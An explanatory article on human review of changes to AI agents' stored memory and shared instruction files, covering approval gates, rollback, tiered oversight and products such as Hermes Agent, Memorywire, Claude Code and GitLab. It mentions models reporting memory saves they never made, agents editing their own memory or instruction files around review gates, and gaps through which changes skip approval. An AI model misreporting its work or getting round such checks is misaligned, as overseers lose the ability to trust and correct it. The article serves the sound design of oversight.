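# Human review of changes to an AI system's memory and standing instructions

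## What an AI system stores and how its instructions change

Human review of an AI system's memory and standing instructions is how people approve, inspect or undo changes to the text that steers the system from one session to the next. That text may be a note that a coding assistant wrote about a project, a file of rules that a company gives to every assistant its staff use, or a profile of one user's habits. This text matters because a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, doesn't retain anything from a conversation by itself. Training sets its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and in the systems discussed here they stay the same while people use it. If an assistant seems to recall something from last week, other software has added the relevant text to the model's input again.

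### How stored text returns to the model

OpenAI tells developers that each request for text is "independent and stateless", so even within one conversation, software has to resend the earlier messages with each new one. The context window limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a single request can use, including the input, the output and any intermediate reasoning. If nothing resupplies the old messages after a session ends, the next session starts empty.

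Memory here means text or data that an AI system stores in one session and can use in a later one, and a memory store is the set of files or the database that holds it. The simplest way to use a store is to copy its contents into the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the user's first message. Hermes Agent does this. An agent is an assistant that works through tools over many steps. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, Hermes Agent keeps two small text files, one of notes (at most 2,200 characters) and one about the user (at most 1,375), and software copies both into the system prompt when a session starts. The copy doesn't change during the session, so a note saved partway through reaches the prompt only when the next session starts. Other systems leave the text in a folder for the agent to open when needed. The memory stores in Anthropic's *Using agent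 memory* work this way, and a short entry in the system prompt gives the folder's location.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts the whole cycle into two formulas:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t,\ x_t,\ a_t,\ o_t,\ r_t)$$

The subscript $t$ counts steps. At each step the agent receives an input $x_t$, such as a user's message or the result of a tool. $M_t$ is the memory, $\mathcal{R}$ is the procedure that retrieves from it whatever seems relevant to the input, and $g_t$ is the current goals. The policy $\pi_\theta$, in practice the language model with its parameters $\theta$, turns these into an action $a_t$, which might be a reply or a command. In the second formula, the updating procedure $\mathcal{U}$ computes the next memory, $M_{t+1}$, from the old memory, the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the environment,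 and any score or reward $r_t$. Du stresses that a well-designed $\mathcal{U}$ not only appends but also summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes. Human review gives a person some say over $\mathcal{U}$.

### How a wrong note keeps working

Suppose a coding agent runs a project's tests while Redis, a database the tests depend on, isn't running. The tests fail. The useful lesson would be to start Redis first, but the agent stores the line "API tests are broken, ignore failures". The next day, during a different task, $\mathcal{R}$ returns the line, and the agent finishes its work without looking into a failure that this time has a real cause. The log of that session shows a completed task with the failures ignored. If software later extracts lessons from past logs, it may well produce the same rule again, now apparently supported by two sessions. Deleting the original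 note at that point doesn't change the logs.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Their direct evidence for it is modest. They found associations between earlier stored rules and later ones, which fit the account but don't prove that one caused the other. A separate comparison is more telling. In four settings, with two models on simulated household chores and online shopping, agents that discarded their self-generated guidance after each task succeeded more often than agents that stored it for reuse, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. This counts against keeping unchecked general rules, but it has little bearing on plain facts such as a server's address.

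Errors in memory fade, at least in some systems. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, built 144 conversations of 15 turns, inserted one false statement at the third turn, and kept the cases in which the falsehood got into memory. One turn later, two open models repeated it in ordinary answers 58 and 64 percentage points more often than in matched conversations without the error. After twelve turns, the excess had dropped to 4 and 7 points. The trace in memory lasted longer, and a direct question could bring the error back after it had vanished from ordinary answers. A running summary gradually lost the error, while a store of separate entries kept it. With one of the models, the researchers also tried repairs shortly after the error. Restoring the conversation alone removed 27.5% of the remaining effect, restoring the memory alone removed 70.2%, and restoring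 both removed 98.3%. Both models have about seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current commercial standards, so the order of these results matters more than the exact rates.

A note can be correct when the system writes it and become wrong later. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a user who asks for dinner suggestions in Singapore, flies home, and keeps getting restaurants in Singapore. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that faulty records are often unavoidable even when people inspect the agent's work. In one driving agent, for instance, the planned path always differs somewhat from the best one.

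### Kinds of stored text

Stored texts differ in who writes them, how many sessions they reach and how long they last.

| Stored text | Usual author | Reach | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's system prompt | The company behind the product | Conversations across that product | Until the vendor replaces it |
| Organisation's instruction file | IT or operations staff | Every session on the machines they manage | Until staff replace it |
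| Project instruction file | People working on the project | Anyone who runs an agent in the project | As long as the project keeps the file |
| Skill | Vendor, partner firm, administrator, user or agent | Tasks that match its description | Until someone edits or removes it |
| Agent's own notes | The agent | One user or project, or more if several share a store | Until the agent or a person removes or condenses them |
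| User profile | The agent or a background process | One user's sessions | Until the agent or a person revises it |

Vendor prompts, organisation files and project files are canonical instructions, the authoritative text that a system is told to follow in every session. People outside the vendor can see only some of the vendor's prompts. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt for each current model in the Claude apps, but other chats, including those with web search on, use unpublished versions. Anthropic also revises the prompt periodically, and those updates don't apply to developers who use the model through its API.

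Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, which covers its coding agent Claude Code, describes an organisation-wide file that individual users cannot switch off. It also distinguishes instruction files that people write from notes that the agent writes. Many other coding agents read a project file called AGENTS.md, which is ordinary text with no required headings. A large project can contain dozens of these files; the Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md* page counts 88 in OpenAI's main repository. The file nearest to the code in question takes precedence, so a reviewer has to know which folder each file governs.

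A skill is a saved procedure that an agent loads when needed. Anthropic's *Skills overview* explains that the agent starts with only each skill's name and short description, about 100 tokens per skill, and loads the full text when a task matches the description. The description deserves as much scrutiny as the procedure, because the agent will load a sound procedure for the wrong tasks if its description is careless.

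Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* distinguishes a personality file, which the user writes, from the profile and notes that Hermes Agent writes about the user and the work. Information does not pass between them, so a user who puts their name in the personality file does not add it to the profile.

Anthropic describes both instruction files and notes as context that the model is not guaranteed to follow, and warns that when two rules conflict, the model may follow either one. To be certain of blocking an action, an organisation has to use settings that the surrounding software enforces, such as permission settings.

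### Three ways a change arises

The most common change is probably one the agent makes during a session. When it learns something, or the user asks it to remember something, it calls a tool to add, alter or remove an entry. Small details of how the tool works can cause damage. For example, Nous Research withdrew a "replace" operation because models used it to change a phrase and erased the other facts in the same entry. When the notes file is full, the agent has to shorten or delete older entries in the same batch as the new one, so a change that looks like an addition may also delete information. Weaker models also report saves they never made, so the only way to confirm what the agent stored is to check the file.

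Changes also come through edits to an instruction file. A person may write the edit or ask an agent to draft it. Claude Code can survey a codebase and write a first version of the file. If one already exists, it suggests improvements and leaves the original alone. Such a suggestion is a proposed change, meaning an addition, edit, merge or deletion that has been drafted but does not yet affect behaviour. Teams often keep project files under version control, software that keeps earlier versions and can display a diff, which shows exactly what a change adds and removes.

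Finally, background consolidation rereads past sessions and rewrites memory without anyone asking for it during a conversation. ChatGPT does this. In Anthropic's *Dreams*, a job takes an existing memory store and 1 to 100 session transcripts, runs for minutes to a few hours, and produces a second store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. The job leaves the original unchanged, so a developer can read the new store and adopt or discard it. Hermes Agent has a smaller version, a review that runs after a turn of conversation and may save a note or revise a skill.

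Rewriting in bulk can remove an instruction that no one proposed to delete. Du describes an agent that repeatedly condenses its history. An instruction from the first day, never to call the production database directly, may survive the first summary but be gone by the third. A reviewer reading the third summary would have to notice that it was missing.

### What counts as review

Three choices define a review procedure, and the first is when the review happens. An approval gate keeps a proposed change out of use until a named person accepts it. Retrospective review means inspecting a change after it has taken effect. The usual remedy is then rollback, which returns a store or file to an earlier version. Hermes Agent offers both. Its gate is off by default, and while it is off, the user gets a brief notice that memory has changed and can edit or delete the entry later. When the gate is on,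 the agent either asks for approval immediately or puts the change on a pending list.

People can also review changes one at a time or in batches. In Hermes Agent, a reviewer can decide on one pending entry or on all of them at once. A consolidated store arrives as a single large batch. The choice between the two methods depends partly on size. A memory entry fits into a chat message, but a skill usually doesn't, so Hermes Agent shows a one-line summary of a skill change and keeps the full diff on a separate screen. A reviewer who approves the change from the summary alone hasn't reviewed the full diff.

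Who should review a change depends on its content. A user is the best judge of a note about their own preferences. A maintainer, the person responsible for a project or a deployment, knows which other instructions a new rule might contradict. Some content needs a subject expert. For example, if an agent that helps triage patients stores an allergy record, a clinician can tell whether the record is right, but the engineer who runs the agent probably can't. These choices can be combined in any way, so "human review" may mean a clinician checking each entry beforehand or a user skimming a month of changes afterwards.

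### Approving a change and approving an action

Many agents already ask permission before they run a command, but approving a memory change covers more than approving a command. In the notation above, permission for a command covers a single $a_t$ and ends once the command has run, and the reviewer can see both the command and the task that led to it. Approving a memory change means approving $M_{t+1}$, which $\mathcal{R}$ can draw on at every later step, in tasks that nobody has thought of yet. To judge "ignore failures" properly, a reviewer would have to foresee which failures the instruction would apply to.

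In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that stored text can come to authorise behaviour. An old preference may silently determine a tool's settings, and a months-old summary may override fresh evidence because it ranks higher in a search. They propose six questions about any stored item: what permits it to influence an action (authority), who and what it applies to (scope), whether anyone can revise it (mutability), where it came from (provenance), whether its effects can be reversed (recoverability), and whether it serves as evidence, preference, policy, skill or commitment (actionability). Someone approving a single command can answer most of these questions by looking at the screen.

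Approving each action cannot replace reviewing memory either, because a stored note affects both which actions the agent proposes and which it never proposes. In the Redis example, the agent fails to investigate, so it makes no request that a person could refuse.

A lasting change is in some ways easier to handle than a live command. It affects nothing outside the store until a later step reads it, so a reviewer has more time to examine it. People can also restore the old text, whereas they cannot unsend an email, but restoring it does not undo anything the agent did in the meantime.

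There are four views on how much human review these changes need. The first is that a person should approve every change before it takes effect. The second is that a person should approve changes to shared instructions, but not to an agent's private notes. The third is that changes should take effect without prior approval, and people should inspect them afterwards and undo them if needed. The fourth is that automated checks, which can be programs or models, should accept, reject or flag changes, and people should review only the exceptions.

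## The view that a person should approve every change first

The case for approving every change in advance starts from the way agents reuse memory. A wrong note can distort every later task for which software retrieves it, while a wrong answer usually does its damage once, in front of the person who asked for it. The people who receive the distorted results may never see the note. A reviewer can reject a note like the one in the Redis example, which is a single line, before it is ever used. If it has already been used twenty times, someone has to notice a problem, trace it to the stored line, and recheck twenty pieces of work.

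Late repair also tends to be incomplete. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, part of an error's effect remained after the memory was repaired. A deleted rule can also return from old logs.

Another argument for approving every change is that someone will then have agreed to every line the agent has stored. Nous Research tells users of Hermes Agent not to let two agents share one set of memory files, because each would build on the other's entries until the files held "state neither of them (nor you) authored". A single agent that rereads and revises its own notes for months could drift in a similar way.

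The strength of the case depends on numbers that vary between deployments. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes, three of them bad, and a reviewer who spends a minute on each change catches two of the three. If each of those two would have misled the agent 20 times, with ten minutes of work lost each time, approving changes first saves 400 minutes of work for 100 minutes of reading. If each would have misled the agent only four times, it saves 80 minutes and isn't worthwhile. Reviewing the same changes a week after they take effect also takes 100 minutes. Compared with that later review, prior approval prevents the harm that the bad changes it catches would have done during the week, but the agent has to work without the 97 good ones until the reviewer approves them. Both comparisons assume that reviewers read what they approve, which they don't always do.

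Even a careful reviewer can judge a note only by what is true at the time. A reviewer could correctly approve "The user is in Singapore", but the note would become false when the user left. People who want prior approval therefore still need a way to find entries that have gone out of date.

### How memorywire holds a change

*Memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes an approval gate in detail. Memorywire is a wire format, an agreed structure for messages between agents and memory stores. It defines five operations: remember adds an entry, recall searches for entries, forget deletes them, merge combines duplicates, and expire removes entries that meet some condition, such as age.

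Suppose the store holds the entry "Alice is allergic to peanuts", and the agent learns that she is allergic to tree nuts too. It sends a remember request containing its own identifier, the type of memory (here, a fact) and the new text. The request can also include a confidence between 0 and 1, an expiry date for the memory, its source, and a flag called approval_required, which is false unless the calling program sets it to true.

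If the developer has connected the review component and either the flag is true or the request matches a policy rule, the software compares the request with current memory and sends a review message. The reviewer's decision also comes back in a fixed format.

| Message | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Review request | Operation | Remember, forget or merge |
| | Agent | The identifier of the agent that wants the change |
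| | Original request | The request as the agent sent it |
| | Diff | The difference between the proposal and current memory |
| | Reasoning (optional) | An explanation of the change |
| Reply | Approved | Yes or no |
| | Reviewer | Who decided |
| | Reviewed at | The time of the decision |
| | Reason (optional) | Why the reviewer decided this way |

While the new entry awaits approval, it sits in the same database table as the live ones. The software leaves the table's "deleted at" column empty for live entries and sets it to −1 for pending ones. Every search skips rows where that column isn't empty, so the agent cannot retrieve the pending entry. A reviewer can still see it on a separate screen, with a "pending" label.

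If the reviewer approves, the software empties the column and the entry goes live. If the reviewer rejects, the software deletes the row, and the operator's policy determines whether it can be recovered. The reviewer can also merge the new entry with an old one, or delete an older entry that the new one replaces. For Alice, plain approval would leave two overlapping notes about allergies, so merging seems the better choice. But memorywire's default merge keeps the entry named as the main one in the request, and if that is the old entry, the mention of tree nuts could be lost. Another setting combines the content of both. A log records each decision and the reviewer's identity.

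### What gets past it

This gate covers remember, forget and merge, but not recall or expire. Recall only reads memory, so leaving it out doesn't matter much to someone who wants control over changes. Munirathinam logs every recall, which lets people spot mass copying afterwards, and is considering requiring approval for reads in a later version.

Exempting expire from review is a bigger gap. A single expire request can delete every entry older than a given age, below a given confidence level, or unused for a given number of days, and no reviewer sees the list first. In three of the five memory stores the software supports, an expire request with no conditions matches every entry. Munirathinam calls this the wrong default and plans to make all five stores refuse such requests. Requiring a person to approve every change would mean requiring approval for expire requests too.

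Even among the operations the gate covers, a request waits for approval only if it is flagged or matches a rule. Other requests go straight into memory. An agent acting on bad instructions might leave the flag out, and then only a matching rule would stop the entry. Munirathinam plans a setting that would let an operator require approval by source, type or content without changing every program that writes to the store.

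The review screen has an option that further relaxes the approval requirement. When it is on, the software tracks which kinds of change a reviewer always approves or always rejects. After a set number of consistent decisions, it lets changes of an approved kind through without asking and logs each one. This would reduce repetitive work, such as approving repeated notes about file formatting. But a reviewer may have approved every change because they were all good or because the reviewer had stopped reading, and the software can't distinguish the two. Once the option takes effect for a kind of change, an automated check decides instead of a person, so strict supporters of prior approval should probably leave it off, or at least not use it for changes that affect what an agent may do.

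The log also doesn't reliably show who approved a change. The review screen requires no login unless the operator sets an access token, which all reviewers share. Munirathinam lists individual accounts as a feature for a later version.

Memorywire is one independent author's reference implementation of a draft format, and there is no evidence that many people use it. A community group hosted by the web standards body W3C is basing its work on agent memory on a different draft protocol, according to W3C's *Charter — AI Agent Memory Interoperability Community Group* (2026). Munirathinam tested the mechanism, and a flagged entry stayed pending in all five supported stores. No one has studied people using the review screen. A planned study of 10 to 20 operators would mainly compare how long review and blind approval take, which wouldn't show whether reviewers catch bad entries.

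### Gates in working products

In September 2025, Augment Code, which makes a coding assistant, released a feature that let users review memories before its agent saved them. Until then, its agents had saved memories on their own, and users could check them only by opening the raw memory file. Augment Code's *How we built Memory Review* (2025) reports that low-quality entries piled up and users complained about their lack of control. With the new feature, the agent drafted memories during the conversation, and a button in its turn summary showed how many were pending. The user could approve, edit or discard each one without leaving the chat.

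The edit option is useful because many bad notes are nearly right. A developer who saw the draft "API tests are broken, ignore failures" could change it to "start Redis before running the API tests".

Augment Code's *Agent Memory Review* (2025) announced the feature for VS Code and JetBrains editors. Hingel's later guide for the company, *Agent Memory vs. Context Engineering* (2026), recommends reviewing all pending memories in one pass at the end of a session, arguing that people judge them better while they still remember the work. That seems plausible, though Hingel offers no measurements. A developer can also promote an approved memory to the team's version-controlled shared rules.

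It isn't clear whether Memory Review still exists. Hingel described it in the present tense in April 2026, but Augment Code's *Feature availability*, which lists what each editor supports, has no row for it, and in November 2026 the company's documentation index had no page on it for either editor. The company may have withdrawn the feature or may just not document it. Unlike Memory Review, the company's newer cloud product, Cosmos, by default lets an agent write explicit feedback from people straight into memory, according to Augment Code's *Memory*. In interactive sessions, the agent tells the user after it has saved something, and the user can then correct or veto the entry.

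Hermes Agent has two settings that hold changes until a person approves them. Nous Research's *Skills System* describes skills.write_approval, which covers skills. A matching setting, memory.write_approval, covers the agent's notes and the user profile. Both are off by default. With the skills setting on, every creation, edit or deletion of a skill waits for approval, including changes to its supporting files. Pending changes survive a restart. Chat apps cut long diffs short, so someone who reviews from a phone may have to open the command line later to see the whole change. Nous Research suggests requiring approval in secure environments and for small models that misjudge what they have learned.

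The memory setting has an exception. Even when the gate is off, Nous Research requires the user's approval before the background review that runs after a conversation can change or remove an existing memory entry. The review can add new entries without approval. This distinction makes sense because a user can easily delete a needless addition later but may never notice that a correct entry is gone.

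### An order count that was too high

Human approval can add knowledge that the agent lacks, as well as keep bad text out. *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*, from the data platform company Snowflake, follows one correction through such a process. Snowflake's demonstration agent answers questions about a retailer's sales by writing database queries. Its developers deliberately gave it a description of the data that omits three business rules: "revenue" means net revenue, the fiscal year starts in February, and orders in the channel labelled INTERNAL are tests.

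A user asks how many orders the company had in 2025. The agent answers 11,450, but the right number is 10,891. The agent mistakenly included 559 test orders, an error of about 5%. Many people would have accepted the figure, but this user clicks the thumbs-down button and writes that the order count looks too high.

The complaint doesn't include a cause, but it does include the identifier of the answer it refers to. Software can use this identifier to look up the full trace, which contains the question, the agent's query and the results. A language model reads the complaint and the trace, then drafts a lesson. It identifies test orders as a possible cause, but it has no rule for whether the order count should exclude certain channels, so it leaves that as an open question in the draft.

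The draft goes to a domain owner, the person responsible for this part of the business's data. The owner answers that rows whose channel is INTERNAL are test orders, adds that the agent should exclude them from all metrics, and approves the lesson. Software then stores the lesson in a table and indexes it for search. When a different user asks about orders from January through June 2026, the agent retrieves the lesson and correctly answers 5,451. Without the lesson, it answers 5,734.

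The draft contained a question about one metric, and the owner's answer covered all of them, so the lesson could help with later questions about other figures. A mistake by the owner would also have spread. If some of the INTERNAL orders had been real purchases by staff, the approved lesson would have removed them from every report, with a domain owner's authority behind it.

Snowflake then tested the agent with three approved lessons and an identical agent without them on 33 new questions covering various periods, regions and metrics. The agent with the lessons answered all 33 correctly, while the other answered about 16 (48%) correctly. Average response times were similar.

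The gain is large, but Snowflake ran the test under favourable conditions. It used synthetic data, removed three rules, and supplied three lessons that restored them. More importantly for the case for prior approval, it compared approved lessons with no lessons, and didn't test lessons that the model had drafted and stored without review. The model's suspicion about test orders was correct, so an unreviewed version of that lesson might have done nearly as well. The comparison supports giving agents correct business rules, but doesn't show how much the owner's approval contributes. Measuring that would require including plausible but wrong drafts and counting how many the owner stops.

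### What a sound gate needs

An approval step works only if software outside the model enforces it, since the model may ignore an instruction such as "ask before you save". In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates*, a tutorial for developers, the model writes a small program that can search a knowledge base freely, but the developer has marked the method for saving a document as requiring approval. When the program reaches that method, the runtime (the software that executes the program) pauses before the upload so the user can see the document's name and full text. If the user approves, the save goes ahead. If the user rejects it, the program ends without saving. The user can also undo an approved save later.

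The approval requirement also has to cover every way an agent can change its memory. Many agents can edit files or run commands, and an agent that can open its own memory file may be able to change it without the memory tool. In a coding agent from Avala AI, only a command that the user types can change the team's shared memory, and the model's file-writing tools can't access the folder that holds it. Nous Research warns that skill folders outside the main Hermes directory don't get such protection automatically. If the Hermes process can write to a shared folder, the agent can change the skills in it, so a team that wants those skills to stay fixed has to set file permissions that block the process from writing there.

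"Pending" should also mean that nothing uses the change yet. AuditAgent, a scanning tool that keeps a knowledge base for each project, uses its proposed changes in the current scan whatever the reviewer decides, according to Nethermind's *Reviewing Memory Updates*. The decision affects only later scans, so a false entry can distort the current results before anyone has looked at it. Some of this is hard to avoid, because the session in which an agent drafts a note usually still has the underlying text in its context window. But the user should at least know that rejecting a note won't correct the work already under way.

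Approval has to apply to the exact text that the reviewer saw, so a diff that a chat app has cut short isn't enough. Software commonly enforces this by computing a fingerprint of the proposed text when it displays it, and refusing the approval if the fingerprint has changed by the time the reviewer clicks. Memorywire identifies a pending entry by its number, its agent and its pending status, which is safe only if nothing can edit the entry while it waits. The reviewer should also see how far the change will reach, because an entry that is harmless as a personal preference can be a nuisance when it applies to everyone on a project. In GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, the permission prompt for storing a memory now shows whether the entry is a personal preference or a fact that all contributors to the project will share, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion,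 scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026).

Memory can change while a proposal waits for approval. Suppose an entry gives the port number of a test server, and on Monday an agent proposes correcting the number. On Tuesday an administrator rewrites the entry because the team has moved to a new server. If someone approves Monday's proposal on Wednesday, the software might put the old server's port into the new server's entry. Nous Research's Hermes Agent prevents this by storing the full text of the entry that each pending edit or removal targets. If the entry has changed since the proposal, the software blocks the approval and leaves the proposal on the list for the user to reject.

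New entries are harder to protect than edits, because the software has no existing text to check for changes. A proposed note may duplicate or contradict something added to the store after the agent drafted it. In Cloudflare's tutorial, for example, the program searches for an onboarding guide and saves a new one only if it finds none. After approval, the runtime replays the program but reuses the recorded search result, so a guide that a colleague added in the meantime would not prevent the save. A safer gate would repeat such checks at approval and show the reviewer a new diff if the result had changed.

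Finally, old requests should expire. The longer a proposal waits, the more likely it is that the facts have changed and that the reviewer has forgotten the work it came from. Long queues make such waits common. The systems described here do more to preserve old requests than to expire them. Hermes Agent keeps pending skill changes across restarts, and Cloudflare's runtime can hold an approval open while the agent hibernates. Memorywire lets an agent set an expiry date for a memory, but its review message has no field for a deadline. When a deadline passes, the software should treat the proposal as rejected, because treating silence as consent would approve changes that nobody had reviewed, such as those proposed while the reviewer was on holiday. The software should also tell the user, who can have the agent draft the proposal again from current information.

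## The view that only shared instructions need approval

People who hold this view would keep the approval gate for text that many sessions load, and let an agent write its private notes freely. The reading-time example used for prior approval has a general form. Let $p$ be the chance that a change is bad, $d$ the share of bad changes that a reviewer catches, $n$ the number of tasks a bad change would mislead before someone corrected it, $c$ the cost of each misled task, and $t$ the time one review takes. Approval beforehand is worth its cost when

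$$p\,d\,n\,c > t$$

With the numbers from the reading-time example, the two sides are equal at $n = 5$. A bad line in a file that forty developers share can mislead five tasks in a morning, while a note that only one developer's agent reads may never mislead that many, because the developer notices the odd results and deletes it. Canonical instructions have a large $n$ and mistakes that are hard to reverse have a large $c$, but most private notes have neither.

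A mistake in a shared file can also affect people who had no part in making it. Someone with a bad line in a private note can open the file and delete it, but a colleague whose agent starts skipping tests because of another person's edit to a shared file has little reason to suspect that file.

Supporters add that reviewers have limited attention. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for companies that build agents on Amazon's cloud, warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals".

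Whether a text counts as "shared" has to depend on how many sessions it reaches, regardless of who wrote it. The facts that GitHub Copilot shares among a project's contributors therefore need approval, even though an agent writes them and they aren't called instructions.

### How a team reviews an instruction file

Many software teams already review code before it joins the project, and the same review can cover shared instructions. Suppose a developer wants to add the line "Start Redis before running the API tests" to AGENTS.md. The developer first creates a branch, a parallel version of the project in which edits affect nobody else, and changes the file there. Their own agent can read the edited file, so this is a good time to check that the new line works.

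Next the developer opens a pull request (a merge request on GitLab), which proposes adding the branch's changes to the main version. The request page shows the diff, in this case one added line. Hosting services such as GitHub and GitLab can look up the file's owner in a list called CODEOWNERS and hold the merge until that person approves. The owner can comment on the line, perhaps asking whether it applies to people who use a shared test server, and the developer can revise the line.

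After approval, someone merges the branch. Colleagues receive the line when they next update their copy of the project, and their agents load it in the next session. Version control keeps the old text, the author and the date, and the hosting service keeps the discussion. Anyone can later find out why the line is there, or take it out.

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, by Aggarwal and Ghalaty of Microsoft (2026), describes a team that used such a process for four weeks. When a reviewer's comment on the agent's code pointed to a mistake that could plausibly recur, the engineer who received the comment turned it into a rule. Changes to the shared file went through pull requests. Each rule's record gives its scope, its reason, the date and the event that prompted it. The file grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18. Seven of the 18 came from human reviewers,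 and the rest came from automated review bots, production errors and what the paper calls self-discovery.

Two of the rules conflicted. Rule 1 required code to close every object that holds a resource, such as a network connection, after using it. Rule 8 forbade this for connections that a shared factory creates and manages. The team noticed the conflict during a code review and narrowed rule 1. Each rule made sense on its own, and a diff that adds rule 8 doesn't show rule 1 unless the two are close together in the file. A reviewer therefore also has to search the rest of the file for rules that the new one contradicts.

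The team tracked nine mistakes, and none recurred after a rule against it was added to the file. This is weak evidence that the rules worked. The team had no comparison group, and the tally counts every later session as a test, although only four of the 11 sessions were mainly for writing code.

### GitLab's rule for its own repository

GitLab requires a dedicated review for every change under the .ai/ folder in its main repository, which holds instructions for coding agents, including Claude Code and GitLab's own assistant, Duo. GitLab does this because a mistake in these instructions affects every contributor's sessions, while a mistake in ordinary code affects one path through the program. Engineers can also release risky code to a few users first or put it behind a switch. GitLab points out that an instruction file has neither safeguard, so a bad edit immediately degrades everyone's results.

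GitLab requires one named person, the "directly responsible individual" for the agents' setup, to approve each change. It asks reviewers to treat the text as a prompt and to object to wording that an agent could misread, background prose that a concrete rule could replace, and anything that repeats or contradicts another file.

Further checks depend on how the file was created. For hand-written instructions, the reviewer compares the text with the practice it describes. GitLab accepts some hand-written rules only as stopgaps, and whoever writes one has to explain why the official documentation doesn't cover the point yet.

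Other files are summaries of that documentation that a language model writes every week. Software opens a draft merge request for each team's summaries. Duo reviews it, a maintainer works through Duo's findings, and then human reviewers compare the result with the source documents to find rules that the model dropped or invented. Software never merges these requests. If someone changes a file after its owner has approved it, the approval lapses.

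GitLab considers the prompt that produces the summaries the riskiest file in the folder, because one bad edit can degrade every summary in the next run. It recommends testing a new version on a sample of summaries before merging it.

The procedure still relies on people in places. The ownership list sends each summary to the team that owns the source documentation, but it may not also require approval from the agents' owner, in which case someone has to remember to ask for it. Another job also copies the summaries into the instructions for Duo's automatic comments on merge requests, and a reviewer who thinks only about coding agents would miss that effect.

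### When to leave a rule out

Even a careful team can approve too many rules, because each one looks useful on its own. A long file leaves less room for the task, and Anthropic warns that files over 200 lines may make Claude follow them less reliably. vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for running language models, tries to keep excess rules out. Its *Editing Agent Instructions* allows 200 lines for AGENTS.md and 300 for each guide to a particular area of the code. When a file exceeds its limit, contributors have to split it or remove something, and they aren't allowed to compress the wording to fit.

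vLLM lists six cases in which contributors should not add a rule.

| Case | What to do instead |
|---|---|
| Agents already behave correctly without it | Test with a prompt first, and leave the file alone if the result is right |
| It responds to a single incident | Prefer a fix in code, such as an automated test |
| It contains a file path, which may change | Describe what to search for |
| Another tool's documentation covers it | Link to that documentation |
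| It contradicts an existing rule | Combine the two |
| Another guide already covers it | Leave the existing text in place |

The Redis line might not meet these criteria. A script that starts Redis before the tests run would help people as well as agents, and would take up no space in the file.

Aggarwal and Ghalaty's team at Microsoft adds and refines rules but rarely removes them. vLLM, by contrast, lists adding a rule after each incident without pruning as a mistake, and asks contributors to offset every addition. The Microsoft team's file stayed small, but four weeks is too short to test their approach. vLLM's practice seems safer for a project that lasts years, provided that someone also reviews the removals.

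### Shared files and private notes in Claude Code

Claude Code separates instructions from Claude's own notes. People write the instructions in CLAUDE.md, or ask Claude to edit it, and share the project's copy through version control. Claude keeps its notes in a separate folder, using a feature called auto memory. They cover the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, ongoing work, and where to find outside information. The notes stay on one machine, and auto memory is on by default in local sessions.

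If a user says "remember that the API tests require a local Redis instance", Claude saves a private note. To make it a shared instruction, the user asks Claude to "add this to CLAUDE.md", or opens the file with the /memory command and types it in. Anthropic suggests adding to the file when Claude makes the same mistake twice, the user has to repeat a correction from an earlier session, a code review catches something Claude should have known, or a new teammate would need the information.

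Promoting a line to CLAUDE.md doesn't by itself involve a reviewer. Colleagues receive the line only after someone commits the file and shares it, and at that point the team can object in a pull request. But a CLAUDE.md in a user's home folder applies to all of that user's projects and to nobody else, so a team has to decide what needs approval by a file's location rather than its name.

### Which edits still prompt the user

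Claude Code doesn't ask before every edit to a shared file. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor start in auto mode by default. In this mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews certain actions in place of the user, but it doesn't review ordinary edits in the working folder. Claude Code treats a list of protected paths more strictly. The list includes the .claude folder, which holds project settings and sometimes extra rules, but not a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md in the project's main folder. The auto memory notes are also exempt.

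A September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the outcome for protected paths in each mode. Combined with the newer list, it implies the following for five of the six modes.

| Mode | CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md in the main folder | Settings and rules in .claude |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Accept edits | Edits without asking | Asks the user |
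| Auto | Edits without asking | The classifier decides |
| Don't ask | Refuses unless a rule allows the edit | Refuses |
| Bypass permissions | Edits without asking | Edits without asking |

In the sixth, plan mode, Claude normally can't edit files until the user approves a plan.

It makes sense to treat settings more strictly, because a permission setting can change what the program allows, unlike text in CLAUDE.md. But an agent in auto mode can rewrite CLAUDE.md, the team's main instruction file, without asking anyone. The classifier also reads that file when it evaluates later actions, so an unreviewed edit can influence both the agent and the check on it.

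The edit stays on the user's machine until someone shares it. By default, the classifier blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved and from approving its own pull requests. But it lets the agent push changes directly to the main branch. A team that relies on pull requests therefore needs branch protection, a hosting service setting that blocks direct pushes. A user who wants to see each edit can add an "ask" rule, which forces a prompt even in auto mode.

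### Sorting changes into tiers

If only shared instructions need approval, a private note about a patient's medicine gets no more review than a private note about spelling. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides an agent's actions by impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions autonomously, notifies an operator of medium-risk actions without waiting for approval, and waits for a person to approve high-risk or irreversible ones. AWS wrote these tiers for actions in general, but they fit memory changes too.

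| Sample change | Sessions it reaches | Likely harm if wrong | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use British spelling", in one user's profile | That user's | Text the user can easily correct | Autonomous |
| "The API tests need Redis", in one developer's notes | That developer's, on one project | Some wasted work | Notify |
| "Skip the API tests for small changes", in a project's AGENTS.md | Every contributor's | Faults that reach customers | Approve |
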